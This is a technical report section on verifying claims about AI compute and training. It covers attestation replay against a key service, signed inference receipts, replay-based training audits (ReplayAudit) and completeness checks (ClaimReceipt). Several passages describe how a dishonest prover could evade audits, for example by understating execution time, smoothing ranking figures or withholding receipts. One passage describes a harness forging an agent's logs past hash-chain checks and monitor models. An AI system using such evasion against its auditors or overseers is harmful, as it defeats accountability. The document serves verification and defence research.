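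Cyntrisec's tests of Amazon's key management service show why submitting each document only once isn't enough. The service holds the key to an encrypted model and releases it only to a protected environment running the right software. In February 2026 Cyntrisec sent a correct attestation document and received the key. The service refused four faulty requests: one with the wrong software measurement, one without a document, one with random bytes in place of the document and one with a single altered byte. But when Cyntrisec resent an old document that had already worked, the service released the key again, because it checks the signature and the measurements but not whether the document is fresh.

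Other projects have begun to test such sequences. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) describes a system that issues receipts for policy decisions, and its tests include replays with changed content and simultaneous identical replays. Simultaneous copies pose a separate problem because a verifier may look up both identifiers before it records either. *AID-1-TEST* (Watts, 2026), a draft set of tests for the identity of AI systems, reserves six replay cases as tests of the whole architecture.

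A nonce removes the need for a list, but it protects only the party that chose it. An auditor who checks the receipt a year later didn't choose the nonce, so they can't tell from the receipt alone whether it was fresh.

Tsyrulnikov forbids verifiers to use the sequence number by itself to detect replay, because the number starts again whenever the software restarts and software designed to deceive can write any number. A gap in the numbers may mean that a receipt is missing, but it isn't grounds for rejecting the receipts on either side. Receipts numbered 1, 2 and 4 therefore make a good benign control.

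### What outside evidence can confirm

Since a signature can't make a claim true, Tsyrulnikov sorts the 18 claims into trust classes according to what a verifier could compare them with:

| Trust class | Claims | Evidence for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Self-asserted | Execution time, peak memory, timestamp, sequence number and eight others | None |
| Externally corroborable | Hashes of the model, request and response; nonce | A reference copy of the model, the original request or response, the nonce the verifier sent |
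| Attestation-corroborable | Measurements; hash of the attestation document | The attestation document, once the verifier has validated it |

A negative case for a claim in the lower two rows has to include the evidence as well as the receipt. If a tester alters the response hash and signs the receipt again, the receipt passes all four layers. Only someone who has the response can compute its hash and see that it differs from the one in the receipt.

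The software copies the measurements into the receipt and could alter them on the way, so they shouldn't be read as a report directly from the hardware. To confirm which software ran, a verifier must obtain the attestation document, validate it, compare every measurement byte for byte, and check that the hardware attests to the signing key.

One receipt can therefore have two correct verdicts. On TDX, Intel's version of the technology, the measurements that identify the application are optional claims. If a tester removes them and signs the receipt again, the receipt should still pass the four layers, since optional claims may be absent. But a verifier that is supposed to confirm which application ran should reject it. Tsyrulnikov requires every verifier to report which of these two levels of assurance it has established, and a challenge set would need an expected verdict for each. The twelve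 named vectors cover only the four layers.

### A false execution time

The two claims closest to compute use are self-asserted. The draft's valid example records a 77-millisecond run of MiniLM-L6-v2, a small language model. If a tester changes 77 to 7 and signs the receipt again, a verifier following AIR should still accept it, because Tsyrulnikov treats execution time as informational. An odd value may point to a problem but is "not a verification failure".

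The same example gives a peak memory of 0 megabytes, and it passes all four layers. MiniLM-L6-v2 has 22.7 million parameters, which take about 45 megabytes at two bytes each, so zero can't be the true peak and may be a placeholder. A compute verifier could require the stated memory to be at least the size of its reference copy of the model. That rule would reject the draft's own valid example, so its developers would first have to decide what a zero means.

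The tester needs a measurement from somebody other than the signer to turn the false execution time into a negative case, and a rule for how far the claimed and measured times may differ. Cyntrisec's published timings for MiniLM-L6-v2 include averages of 77 milliseconds in one series timed inside the protected environment, 88 milliseconds in another series timed from the host machine, and 117 milliseconds for a client's full round trip. A client who waited 117 milliseconds can refute a receipt for 500, because the inference can't have lasted longer than the wait. But the client can't refute a receipt for 7 milliseconds, because the network might account for the other 110. A developer who wants to hide compute would understate the time, which is the kind of false claim the client can't refute.

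Catching an understated time requires a lower limit, and the chip's peak speed sets only a very loose one. Cyntrisec ran Llama 3 8B (8 billion parameters) on an H100 and took 12 seconds to generate 50 tokens. Each token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so the 50 tokens took about 8 × 10^11 operations. A chip with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second could in theory do that in 0.8 milliseconds. The signer could therefore understate the time by a factor of about 15,000 without implying a speed above the chip's peak.

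A reference run gives a much tighter limit. The same test averaged 241 milliseconds per token, and a verifier who has the response can check it against the response hash and then count its tokens. The verifier might then reject any receipt whose stated time is less than half the reference time for that model, hardware and number of tokens, with a code such as EXECUTION_TIME_MISMATCH. The negative case would consist of the re-signed receipt, the response and the reference timing. The threshold of one half is arbitrary, and the tester would need honest receipts from faster software to see whether it was too strict. A power meter outside the prover's control, like the current monitor in Kimpson's experiments, could provide a separate check on total activity.

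Honest execution times also depend on how busy the machine is. On an ordinary server without a protected environment, Cyntrisec measured 78 milliseconds for an inference running alone and 546 milliseconds each when eight ran at once, while throughput rose slightly from 12.8 to 14.6 inferences per second. The times on 1,000 receipts from the busy server would add up to 546 seconds, although the server finished the work in about 69. A verifier that took the sum for machine time would accuse an honest operator of claiming about eight times the hours available. A compute challenge set should therefore include receipts from a busy server as benign controls.

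### Adding a compute total

Adding a FLOP total to an AIR receipt would require a new version of the format, because verifiers must reject any claim they don't recognise. Chueayen's draft has the same restriction and shows some of the problems that new numeric fields can cause.

Chueayen's receipts record whether a system allowed or blocked a request to a language model. They include one unsupported number, an estimate of the money saved by blocking, which verifiers must not treat as proof of any saving. The draft comes with valid and invalid receipts as test vectors. A verifier must accept every valid receipt and reject every invalid one, but the draft doesn't require particular error codes. If a test vector contradicts the written rules, the rules prevail and the vector should be corrected.

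One of those rules concerns duplicate fields. The receipts use JSON, a common text format, and programs differ in which value they use when a field appears twice. If a compute receipt listed chip-hours first as 40,000 and then as 4,000, two inspectors could check the same valid signature and read different totals. Chueayen requires verifiers to reject any receipt with duplicate field names, and Tsyrulnikov has a similar rule.

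Very large numbers can cause problems even when everyone is honest. To check a signature, the verifier has to reproduce the exact text that was signed, and common programs write numbers of 10^21 or more in different ways. Chueayen therefore forbids issuers to sign such numbers. The four-hour job with 10,000 chips performed 5.76 × 10^22 FLOP, which is over the limit. AIR uses a binary format, but its ordinary whole numbers stop at about 1.8 × 10^19, so the total wouldn't fit there either. Counting in units of 10^15 FLOP would solve the problem in both formats by reducing the total to 57,600,000. Testing a new field only on small inferences would never reach either limit, so the benign controls should include an honest receipt for a full-sized training job.

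## Falsified training records: the ReplayAudit experiments

An AIR verifier can't refute an understated execution time, because it has nothing reliable to compare the number with. For training, a verifier can create its own comparison by repeating part of the work. *REPLAYAUDIT*, a November paper by Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), describes a system that does this for outsourced fine-tuning, in which a client pays another company to train an existing language model further on the client's data. The company is the prover, and it might skip steps, change the agreed settings or invent its records. The client or its auditor is the verifier.

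*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) introduced the idea of checking a training run by replaying parts of it. The prover saves the model's weights at regular intervals and records which data it used in between. The verifier repeats the training that produced the largest weight changes and tolerates small differences from the saved weights. The aim was to prove that somebody had done the computation needed to train a model, for instance in a dispute over who owned it. Other researchers later found ways to forge these proofs with less computation than training requires. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) adapted the approach for regulators, who may want to check both the data and the compute behind a model. The prover hands over a training transcript containing the data, the code and the saved weights. A model temporarily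 fits the data it has just seen unusually well, so the verifier can test, without retraining, whether each set of weights followed the claimed data. These tests took about 1.3 per cent as much compute as the original training. They detected transcripts spliced together from two runs, invented intermediate weights, and data that the prover had declared but left out. They couldn't detect undeclared extra data, because the verifier doesn't know what to test for. Retraining a segment can reveal the extra data, but only if the verifier picks the right segment.

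### Commit, seal, draw, replay

Training proceeds in numbered steps. At each step the model processes a batch of examples, the software calculates the loss (a measure of the model's error), and a program called the optimizer adjusts the weights. ReplayAudit has five phases:

1. Before training, the client and the prover agree on a specification, which includes the base model and the training settings. The client commits to the dataset with a Merkle root.
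2. After every step, the prover writes a record and commits to it with a hash. The record contains hashes of the batch and of the training state before and after the step, a link to the previous record, the reported loss, the learning rate (which scales each adjustment) and the update norm, which is the overall size of the change in the weights. Every few steps, the prover also stores a checkpoint.
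3. When training ends, the prover seals the run by handing over a hash chain and a Merkle root that cover all the records.
4. Only then does the verifier draw a random set of steps to check.
5. For each of these steps, the verifier loads the last checkpoint before it, repeats the training from there and compares the results with the sealed records.

Along with the weights, a checkpoint has to contain the optimizer's running averages from earlier steps, the learning-rate schedule, the state of the random number generator and the current position in the dataset, because the next update depends on all of them. If any of these were missing, an honestly recorded step could give a different result when replayed.

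With a checkpoint every g steps, the replay of step i starts from checkpoint

κ(i) = g · ⌊(i − 1)/g⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. For g = 5 and i = 35, this gives 30, so the verifier repeats steps 31 to 35. For step 51 it gives 50, which leaves only one step to repeat. But the verifier also uses the change in loss since the previous step, so it has to replay steps 46 to 50 as well to confirm the loss at step 50.

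Xia and colleagues tested a simpler version of this design on real language models. Their version uses the verifier's own random number generator instead of the design's public service, so an outsider has to trust the verifier about when and how it drew the steps. It also checks the hash and position of each batch, but omits the design's check of a proof that the batch belongs to the agreed dataset.

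### Three falsified steps

Xia and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, for 100 steps with a checkpoint every five. They used LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones. They planted three faults:

| Step | Fault | Value in the record | Value on replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | False loss | 1.567 | 1.317 |
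| 35 | False update norm | 0 | 0.085 |
| 51 | Skipped update | norm of 0 | norm of 0.062 |

The verifier drew steps 1, 5, 6, 7, 10, 11, 34, 35, 51 and 74 and checked them in that order. It accepted the first seven, rejected step 35 and stopped. If it had continued, it would have found two of the three faults, at steps 35 and 51. It would have missed the third, at step 19, because that step was not in the sample and none of the replays would have passed through it. In separate tests, Xia and colleagues had the verifier check each faulty step, and it rejected all three. It also accepted step 1, which was not faulty.

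An auditor can reasonably stop early, since one fault is enough to reject the run. For a tester, though, stopping early is a form of input masking, because ending the check at the step 35 fault leaves the later steps unchecked.

Steps 35 and 51 both have a recorded norm of zero. At step 35 the prover updated the weights and lied about the size of the change. At step 51 it skipped an update that the specification required and correctly recorded no change. In ReplayAudit's written procedure, a wrong loss, norm, batch or training state leads to the same reason code, BINDING_MISMATCH, so a tester can't tell from the code which comparison caught the fault. A more demanding case would be a prover who calculates the update, records its correct norm and then doesn't apply it. The norm would match on replay, and only a comparison of the weights could expose the fault.

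Skipping the update would have saved very little compute, because the prover still ran the model on the batch and calculated the adjustment, which together are nearly all the work in a step.

Training took 363 seconds, and the audit took about 145 seconds even though it stopped at the eighth of its ten drawn steps. By then the verifier had replayed 34 steps, only 16 of them different, because it handled each drawn step separately and repeated some steps several times.

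### Recognising a fault and sampling it

The targeted tests show that the verifier can recognise each of these faults. Whether an audit finds a fault also depends on the draw. Suppose that k of a run's N steps are faulty and that the verifier draws s different steps at random. The first draw misses every faulty step with probability (N − k)/N. If it does, N − 1 steps remain, of which N − k − 1 are sound, so the second draw misses with probability (N − k − 1)/(N − 1). Multiplying all s of these fractions gives the chance of missing every fault, and the chance of detection is

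P = 1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For a run of 200 steps:

| Faulty steps | Chance that 10 draws miss them all | Chance of detection with 10 draws | Draws needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.00% | 5.00% | 180 |
| 5 | 77.17% | 22.83% | 74 |
| 10 | 59.15% | 40.85% | 41 |

Even a verifier that recognises faults perfectly would therefore pass a run with one faulty step 19 times out of 20. A tester who submitted that run once and saw it accepted might wrongly conclude that the comparison was broken. A challenge set needs both fixed-target cases, where the tester chooses the step and expects a definite verdict, and repeated random audits, where the tester expects a certain detection rate. The set should store the random value behind each draw so that others can reproduce the draw.

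The figures in the table count only draws that land directly on a faulty step, but replaying a later step in the same block also passes through the fault. If the fault is in the middle of a five-step block, drawing any of three steps will lead the verifier to it. Five such faults make 15 steps that would expose the prover, and with k = 15 the formula gives a 55.00 per cent chance of detection. Xia and colleagues report the same figure for a uniform draw of ten steps from a run with five skipped updates. The extra replays that confirm the previous loss would raise the chance a little further.

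Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, distinguished cases where the verifier never sampled a fabricated segment from cases where it sampled one and accepted it. In one experiment they trained small image classifiers but skipped the last tenth of the training and filled in the records with copies. The verifier replayed ten random segments of 50 steps from each run and accepted small numerical differences. Of 45 fabricated runs, 22 passed. In 21 of these, none of the ten draws landed on a fabricated segment. This was partly bad luck, since the expected share of runs with no hit was 30 per cent and the actual share was 47 per cent. In the remaining run, the verifier drew the segment in which the real training stopped, but 35 of its 50 steps were genuine, so the error was only 0.58, below the verifier's tolerance of 0.65. More draws would have caught most of the 21, but only a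 stricter tolerance could have made the verifier reject that segment.

Even a low sampling rate is likely to catch widespread falsification. If the verifier replays each step independently with probability p, its chance of replaying at least one of k faulty steps is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 1 per cent, 300 faulty steps give a 95 per cent chance of detection. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) checked 1 per cent of the updates in runs with altered training data, and their detection rates matched the theory almost exactly. They also confirmed that the statistical test of Choi and colleagues doesn't reliably catch added data.

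All these formulas assume that the prover can't predict the draw. Nguyen and colleagues point out that if the draws are revealed gradually during training, the prover knows once all ten have appeared that nobody will check the rest of the run. Xia and colleagues note a similar problem if the prover can prepare several seals and choose one after seeing the random numbers. A challenge set should therefore include a packet whose seal is dated after the draw, which the verifier should reject even if every step in it is honest.

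### Drawing the suspicious steps first

An audit could use less compute if the verifier concentrated on steps that look unusual. ReplayAudit scores each step by how far its change in loss and its update norm lie from the run's medians, relative to their normal spread. About 80 per cent of the draws come from the 15 per cent of steps with the highest scores, and the rest come from all the steps not yet drawn. For ten draws from a 200-step run, eight come from the 30 most unusual steps and two from the 192 not yet drawn.

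Xia and colleagues tested the ranking on six 200-step runs of the 7-billion-parameter model, each with five faulty steps. In three runs they multiplied the learning rate by four at those steps, and in the other three they skipped the updates. The top 30 steps included 9 of the 15 learning-rate changes but only 1 of the 15 skipped updates.

| Method and faults | Faults among the top 30 | Chance that 10 draws hit a fault | Draws needed for 90% |
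|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking, learning-rate changes (three runs) | 3 of 5 in each | 64.02% | 19 |
| Ranking, skipped updates (one run) | 1 of 5 | 30.45% | 33 |
| Ranking, skipped updates (two runs) | 0 of 5 | 5.15% | 92 |
| Uniform draw, either fault | not used | 22.83% | 74 |

When the ranking misses every fault, eight of the ten draws are wasted. Xia and colleagues measured the effect on time with a smaller, 1.5-billion-parameter model trained for 100 steps. They calculated how many draws each method needed for a 90 per cent chance of a hit, then timed complete audits of an honest run with that many draws. For five learning-rate changes, the ranking cut the number of draws from 37 to 12 and the median time by 49 per cent, from 265 to 135 seconds. For ten changes, it cut the time by 67 per cent. For five skipped updates, none of which ranked highly, it needed 46 draws instead of 37 and took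 38 per cent longer.

Xia and colleagues had to know where the faults were to set these numbers of draws, which a real auditor would not. The prover also writes the figures that determine the ranking. When Xia and colleagues replaced the figures at the faulty steps with smoother ones, no faults remained in the top group and the ranking again needed 92 draws. The smoothed figures are also false, but a replay would expose them only if the verifier drew those steps. A challenge set for a ranked audit should include these smoothed records, since a prover who knows the scoring rule has a strong incentive to produce them.

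### Seven families of violation

Xia and colleagues list seven families of violation. The evidence for them varies a great deal:

| Family | Training runs on real language models | Altered copies of records | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step skipping | Skipped updates | None | Yes |
| Compute reduction | None | None | Yes |
| Artifact forgery | False loss and norm | Altered loss, optimizer state and data position | Yes |
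| Transition tampering | None | None | Yes |
| Randomness manipulation | None | None | No |
| Specification falsification | Changed learning rate, swapped batch | None | Yes |
| Seal-integrity violation | None | Edits after sealing | Yes |

The paper doesn't assign every test to a family, so the placement of the false reports, the swapped batch and the altered copies is approximate.

The simulation covered 630,000 audits but did not train any models. It fixed in advance which steps would lead to rejection, then drew samples and counted the hits. The results agreed well with the formulas, but this tested only the arithmetic of sampling, not whether a working verifier would recognise the faults.

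Compute reduction is the attack family closest to a false compute claim, and it appears only in the simulation. Xia and colleagues define it as using smaller batches or a base model that needs less compute. Their list of simulated attacks includes the substitute model but has no separate entry for smaller batches. The nearest thing to a live test is a 20-step run with a tiny two-layer model. At step 7, the prover made up the weight update without running backpropagation, which works out how each weight should change and normally takes most of a step's compute. A public randomness service selected steps 6, 7 and 13 for checking, and the verifier rejected only step 7.

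Xia and colleagues copied the records of an honest run with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, changed one thing in each copy and recalculated the seal so that every hash matched again. These copies resemble the re-signed receipts in earlier examples. The first had a false loss at the step before the one under examination. The verifier caught it by replaying the previous interval, which it did not need to replay just to reproduce the later step. The second had altered running averages in the optimizer, which the verifier detected by comparing training states. The third had a false dataset position and failed the check on that position. With the same model, the verifier also rejected real training runs with false losses, false norms, skipped updates and a swapped batch.

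Some cases concerned the packet rather than the training. The verifier refused records edited after sealing, a wrong checkpoint, a missing checkpoint and missing records. If the prover can't supply a record that the verifier asks for, ReplayAudit rejects the run with the code PROOF_INVALID, because the prover committed to these records in advance and should still have them. The verifier returns "inconclusive" only if its own software or hardware fails during the audit. A challenge set should cover both situations, because a programmer could easily give a crash and a missing file the same verdict. Rejecting both would blame an honest prover for the verifier's crash, while returning "inconclusive" for both would let a dishonest prover avoid rejection by withholding the faulty records.

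### Removing a check to see what gets through

A binding is a field that ties a record to one particular thing. Xia and colleagues removed three bindings, one at a time, and found a fault that got through in each case:

| Missing binding | Fault that the verifier then missed |
|---|---|
| Fingerprint of the specification | Use of a different base model |
| Hash of the batch | Training on data outside the agreed dataset |
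| Hash of the checkpoint | A forged checkpoint in the last block |

Ablations like these show that a negative case depends on the check it is supposed to test. Testers do something similar when they deliberately break a verifier's code to see whether any test fails. The specification fingerprint matters most for compute claims, because a prover who secretly fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model instead of a 7-billion-parameter one would need only about a fifth of the operations per token.

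An earlier revision of the verifier had a gap of this sort. Xia and colleagues built a 20-step record with an invented update at step 7 and a checkpoint every five steps, then submitted forged evidence for steps 8 and 10. The earlier revision accepted both forgeries because it checked only whether each step followed correctly from the state before it, and step 8 did follow correctly from the false result of step 7. The current verifier starts from the checkpoint at step 5, so it must pass through step 7. It rejected both forgeries with BINDING_MISMATCH. When the forger left out the records between the checkpoint and the drawn step, it rejected the forgeries with PROOF_INVALID. It accepted all five honest controls.

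This changes the value of k in the sampling formula. Only step 7 counted as faulty in the earlier revision, but in the current one any draw from steps 7 to 10 exposes the forgery. With five draws from 20 steps, the chance of detection rises from 25 to about 72 per cent, even though the prover has falsified the same single update. To calculate an expected detection rate, a tester must therefore know how far back the verifier replays, as well as which faults were planted.

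### Honest runs that don't match

In 15,000 simulated audits of clean records, ReplayAudit produced no false rejections. If the trials were independent, a true rate above about 0.02 per cent would be unlikely to give this result. But the simulation involved no training, so it couldn't include rounding differences, the main cause of false rejections in practice. Computers round after each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and different chips add long lists of numbers in different orders.

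ReplayAudit compares results bit by bit and avoids the problem by requiring the verifier to use the same type of chip and the same software as the prover. Under these conditions, Xia and colleagues reproduced all 2,100 steps they tested on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The honest 1.5-billion-parameter run also passed all 29 times it was audited in full. Forcing the chips to calculate in a fixed order made training the 7-billion-parameter model 13 to 50 per cent slower, depending on the length of the text samples.

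An exact comparison would reject honest work replayed on different hardware. When Xia and colleagues ran the same matrix multiplications on a GPU and a CPU, 0.04 to 0.2 per cent of the resulting numbers differed. An honest record replayed on the wrong type of chip would therefore be a useful benign control. The verifier should detect the hardware mismatch and return "inconclusive".

Other systems allow for small differences and accept some false rejections in return. Nguyen and colleagues' verifier rejected no honest runs for two of their three types of model, but rejected 4.4 per cent for the image classifiers. The tolerance for those classifiers ranged from 0.05 to 0.84 between verifiers because the chips did not reproduce the calculations exactly. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) set its tolerance by running the same training on several kinds of graphics processor. Its false rejection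 rate was at most 0.5 per cent when the training set-up stayed the same, and at most 1.1 per cent when it reused the tolerance for other datasets, settings and chips.

In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) eliminated the differences by rewriting the basic operations so that Nvidia graphics processors, Apple chips and ordinary processors all round in the same way and add in the same order. Anyone can replay any step of their 1.6-billion-parameter model's training on one of these machines and get exactly the same bits. Training was about five times slower than with optimised standard software. A developer might accept that slowdown for a small public model, but few would accept it for a training run that already costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

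### Compute outside the sealed run

Xia and colleagues state that a successful audit shows that the steps the verifier checked agree with the sealed records, but doesn't establish how much compute the prover spent, whether the whole training history is correct, or whether the final model is any good. Their simulation deliberately includes a harmful run that should pass. The agreed dataset in that run contains poisoned data, and the prover trains on it exactly as specified.

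Replay is better at catching overstated compute claims than understated ones. A prover who claims 200 steps of training but computed only 100 has to invent the rest, and each invented step is a fault the verifier might draw. Jia and colleagues originally had a similar aim, to stop people from claiming work they hadn't done. A developer trying to stay below a regulatory threshold wants to understate its compute. It can train honestly, seal an accurate record and not mention its other runs, including failed attempts and experiments that led to the final settings. Replaying more steps would not expose those runs, or the 74 undeclared jobs in the earlier example, because the verifier can draw only from the sealed records.

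## Missing receipts and incomplete manifests: the ClaimReceipt experiments

No single receipt can show that another is missing, so a verifier can detect an omission only by comparing the receipts with a list fixed beforehand or a record kept by someone else.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that a verifier can't tell from the submitted receipts alone whether any are missing. Suppose that one developer ran 100 jobs and another ran 174, and that both submit the same 100 receipts and claim to have run nothing else. The verifier reads identical records, so it must return the same verdict for both. If it supports the claim, it is wrong about the second developer, and if it refutes the claim, it is wrong about the first. A verifier that must never be wrong can therefore only return "undecidable", Zhao's term for inconclusive. Signatures, hash chains and even a hash of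 the records lodged with an outsider don't help, because they cover only the 100 submitted receipts and not the 74 omitted jobs.

Farley's *Acta Signed Receipts* (2026), an individual Internet-Draft on receipts for decisions by AI agents, forbids a verifier to call a chain of receipts complete unless it has a signed statement of the chain's length and final hash from outside the chain. The last receipt is often the one an operator would most like to hide, and removing it breaks no link. If the operator stores the signed statement next to the receipts, whoever deletes the receipts can delete the statement too. The store in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* numbers its receipts from zero and rejects any gap, but this is only a partial safeguard because losing the last few receipts leaves no gap in the numbers.

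*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested false logs written by a harness, the program that runs an AI agent and writes its log. In 14 of the 28 runs, the harness left out the language model's reply, and in the other 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The harness's own hash chain verified in all 28 runs. Two AI models that read the logs couldn't reliably spot the omissions either. They flagged 7 and 8 of the 14 logs with a missing reply as unfaithful, but one also flagged 5 of 13 honest logs and the other 11 of 14.

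### Sufficient evidence and complete evidence

*ClaimReceipt* (Zhu and Chang, 2026) describes a receipt format and verifier that treat missing evidence separately from false evidence. Zhu and Chang built them to check evaluations of AI agents, but their method for deciding which records a claim needs carries over to compute claims.

The ClaimReceipt experiments grew out of an earlier audit. *When Guardrails Look Effective* (Zhu and Chang, 2026) re-examined a simulation in which an AI buyer and an AI seller negotiate over a hotel room with extras such as breakfast. Two platform rules appeared to raise the combined gain of buyer and seller by an average of 87.4 units with the smallest of three language models. But the sellers who followed the rules had also used a different format for their offers. When everyone used the same format, the increase fell to 7.2 units. Someone with only the final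 scores could have checked the arithmetic without learning that the formats differed.

ClaimReceipt has an exact definition of sufficient evidence. Let φ(x) be the evidence that an execution x leaves behind, and c(x) the true answer to the claim for that execution. The evidence is sufficient for the claim if, for every pair of possible executions x and y,

φ(x) = φ(y) implies c(x) = c(y)

If two executions leave the same evidence, that evidence is sufficient for a claim only when the claim is true of both or false of both. For example, two four-hour jobs might each use 10,000 chips, one at 40 per cent utilisation and the other at 20 per cent. A packet that records only the chips and the hours is identical for both, but the first job performed 5.76 × 10^22 FLOP and the second performed half that. The packet is therefore insufficient for a claim about the exact FLOP total. It is sufficient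 for the claim that the job used 40,000 chip-hours. If it also identifies the chip, it is sufficient for the claim that the job performed no more than 1.44 × 10^23 FLOP.

Whether evidence is sufficient doesn't depend on what the verifier does with it. An empty packet is insufficient even if the verifier avoids mistakes by always returning "inconclusive". Sufficiency does depend on which executions count as possible. If they include one where the prover recorded false hours, the hours in the prover's own receipt are no longer enough to verify even the claim about chip-hours.

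Completeness, which Zhu and Chang call "coverage", is a property of a whole set of records. To test for it, the verifier needs a manifest that lists everything that should produce a receipt and was signed before anyone knew the outcomes. A packet can omit jobs even if it has enough evidence to check every job it includes. It can also have a receipt for every job but too little evidence to check any of them.

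### Tests on 1,392 past records

Zhu and Chang froze the specification before they wrote the verifier, which guards against adjusting the rules to suit the program. They then imported 1,392 records from the hotel simulation. The verifier checks eight claims about a single negotiation, such as the seller's profit, and four about the experiment as a whole, such as whether every group used the same format. For each experiment-wide claim it returns "pass", "invalid" or "inconclusive".

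The verifier recomputed every result exactly. For the 600 negotiations with scripted sellers, it repeated the whole process. For the other 792, it started from the recorded offer, because running a language model again may produce a different one. Its verdict also matched the earlier manual audit in all five cases the auditors had labelled. But five labels are few, and two of the experiment-wide checks never passed on the old data, so a program that always returned "inconclusive" for those two would have done equally well on them. Zhu and Chang therefore added two artificial cases that should pass, and the verifier returned a pass for both.

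Zhu and Chang next removed 13 groups of fields from the evidence, one group at a time. Each removal left at least one claim undecided, which confirmed that the verifier didn't simply accept a stored result when the evidence behind it was missing. The specification already listed which fields each claim depended on, so the test checked the program against that list rather than discovering the dependencies. The test also didn't show that the 13 groups are the smallest possible set, because it didn't cover every combination.

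A tester can do the same with a compute packet. The receipts should keep their stated totals, because the purpose is to find out whether the verifier trusts a total it can no longer check:

| Evidence removed | Claim that the rest no longer settles |
|---|---|
| Utilisation log | The job performed 5.76 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Scheduler log with start and end times | The job used 40,000 chip-hours |
| Specification of the chip | The job performed at most 1.44 × 10^23 FLOP |
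| Signed list of jobs | The packet has a receipt for every job |

In each case, the expected verdict is "inconclusive" for the claim that needs the missing item and unchanged for the others. The tester must sign the packet again after each removal, as with the altered AIR receipts. If a receipt lacks a field that its format requires, the right verdict is rejection, as it is when an AIR receipt lacks a mandatory claim.

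The next test used 11 deliberate faults and eight harmless variations, including reordered fields, extra spaces and a receipt delivered twice. The verifier returned the expected verdict for all 11 faults and raised no false alarms on the variations, but 11 faults chosen by the designers are too few to estimate how many others it would catch. In one fault, a repeated run hid an earlier attempt, while in the matching harmless variation the record kept both attempts. Compute verifiers need to be tested on the same pair. If a four-hour job on 10,000 chips crashes after three hours and runs again from the start, an accurate packet includes all seven hours. A packet with only the successful attempt omits 30,000 chip-hours.

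Zhu and Chang also compared ClaimReceipt with simpler kinds of evidence. Generic signed receipts were not enough to settle any of the 12 claims, and neither were the final scores, even with a full transcript of the negotiation. A ClaimReceipt record with its private evidence was enough for six. Adding the manifest and the rest of the specified evidence settled all 12, but this result follows from the design because Zhu and Chang chose the fields to fit those claims.

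*DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) measures the errors a verifier makes when it checks only that a record exists. The benchmark has 64 artificial cases about decisions by AI agents, most with some evidence removed or in conflict. A check that asked only for a log of the agent's steps wrongly declared the evidence sufficient in 75 per cent of cases, and one that asked for a signed or chained ledger did so in 50 per cent. A stricter program that looked for each required fact never made this mistake, but its average accuracy on individual facts was only 56 per cent. A verifier can avoid false acceptances by seldom finding any evidence sufficient, so testers should also count how often it returns "inconclusive" for a packet that settles the claim.

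### Thirty assignments and one missing receipt

Zhu and Chang had to reconstruct the manifests for the 1,392 old records afterwards, so those records couldn't test completeness. They therefore ran a new experiment with 30 assignments, in which 15 buyers each negotiated once with the platform rules and once without.

In the ClaimReceipt experiments, the researchers first signed the manifest and obtained a timestamp for it from an outside service. Five milliseconds later they issued the first of 30 signed tickets, one for each assignment, and the language model started work only after that. Each negotiation ended with a signed receipt that contained the hash of the previous receipt. The researchers stored the buyer's private values, which the verifier needs to recompute the results, in an encrypted file that only the auditor's key could open.

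With all the evidence, the packet passed. Zhu and Chang then withheld evidence in two different ways:

| Check | Last receipt withheld | All private evidence withheld |
|---|---|---|
| A final receipt for every assignment | inconclusive | pass |
| Same protocol with and without the rules | pass | pass |
| Complete accounts | inconclusive | inconclusive |
| Permission to report the results | refused | refused |

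Removing the last receipt left a valid chain of 29, so neither the signatures nor the hashes revealed the omission. The verifier detected it only because the manifest listed 30 assignments. It returned a special verdict, INCONCLUSIVE_COVERAGE, meaning it could not establish that the record was complete. An auditor could still have checked the other 29 negotiations, but not a total or an average over all 30.

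When Zhu and Chang withheld the private evidence, the completeness check still passed because all 30 public receipts were present. But the verifier could no longer recompute the six economic results or confirm that the sellers had followed the platform rules. It also did not rely on the seller's profit stated in the public receipts, because it couldn't check that figure without the buyer's private values. Zhu and Chang had written down and hashed their prediction before the test, and every verdict matched it.

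The two verdicts need different labels because the auditor should respond to them differently. In the first case the auditor should ask for the receipt for assignment 30, and in the second, for a way to open the encrypted files. Zhao likewise requires an auditor who can't decide a claim to name the record that would settle it.

The tickets and receipts added 0.021 per cent to the time the language model took, and the evidence for each negotiation needed 9.9 kilobytes of storage.

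### A signed list of 30 jobs and 29 receipts

In the compute equivalent, a developer signs a manifest of 30 training jobs and later hands over 29 receipts. Suppose the manifest lists each job as using 10,000 chips for four hours and performing 5.76 × 10^22 FLOP, for a declared total of 1.728 × 10^24. The 29 receipts account for 1.670 × 10^24. The missing job could have performed between zero and 1.44 × 10^23 FLOP, its limit at full speed, so the true total is between 1.670 × 10^24 and 1.814 × 10^24. *AgentEval* (2026), a paper on a system for assessing AI agents, describes three-way verdicts and numerical bounds of this kind as established tools.

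The verdict depends on which claim the developer makes:

| Claim about the 30 jobs | Expected verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| They performed 1.728 × 10^24 FLOP | inconclusive | The total lies inside the possible range |
| They performed less than 10^25 FLOP | accept | The whole range is below the limit |
| They performed at most 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP | reject | The 29 receipts already exceed it |

The verifier can reach the second verdict only if the manifest states the size of the missing job and the verifier has a reason to believe it. The third doesn't depend on the missing receipt, because no further job can reduce the total. Zhao finds that this asymmetry is general, since one authenticated exception can refute a claim about every action even if other records are missing, whereas supporting the claim requires evidence about every action.

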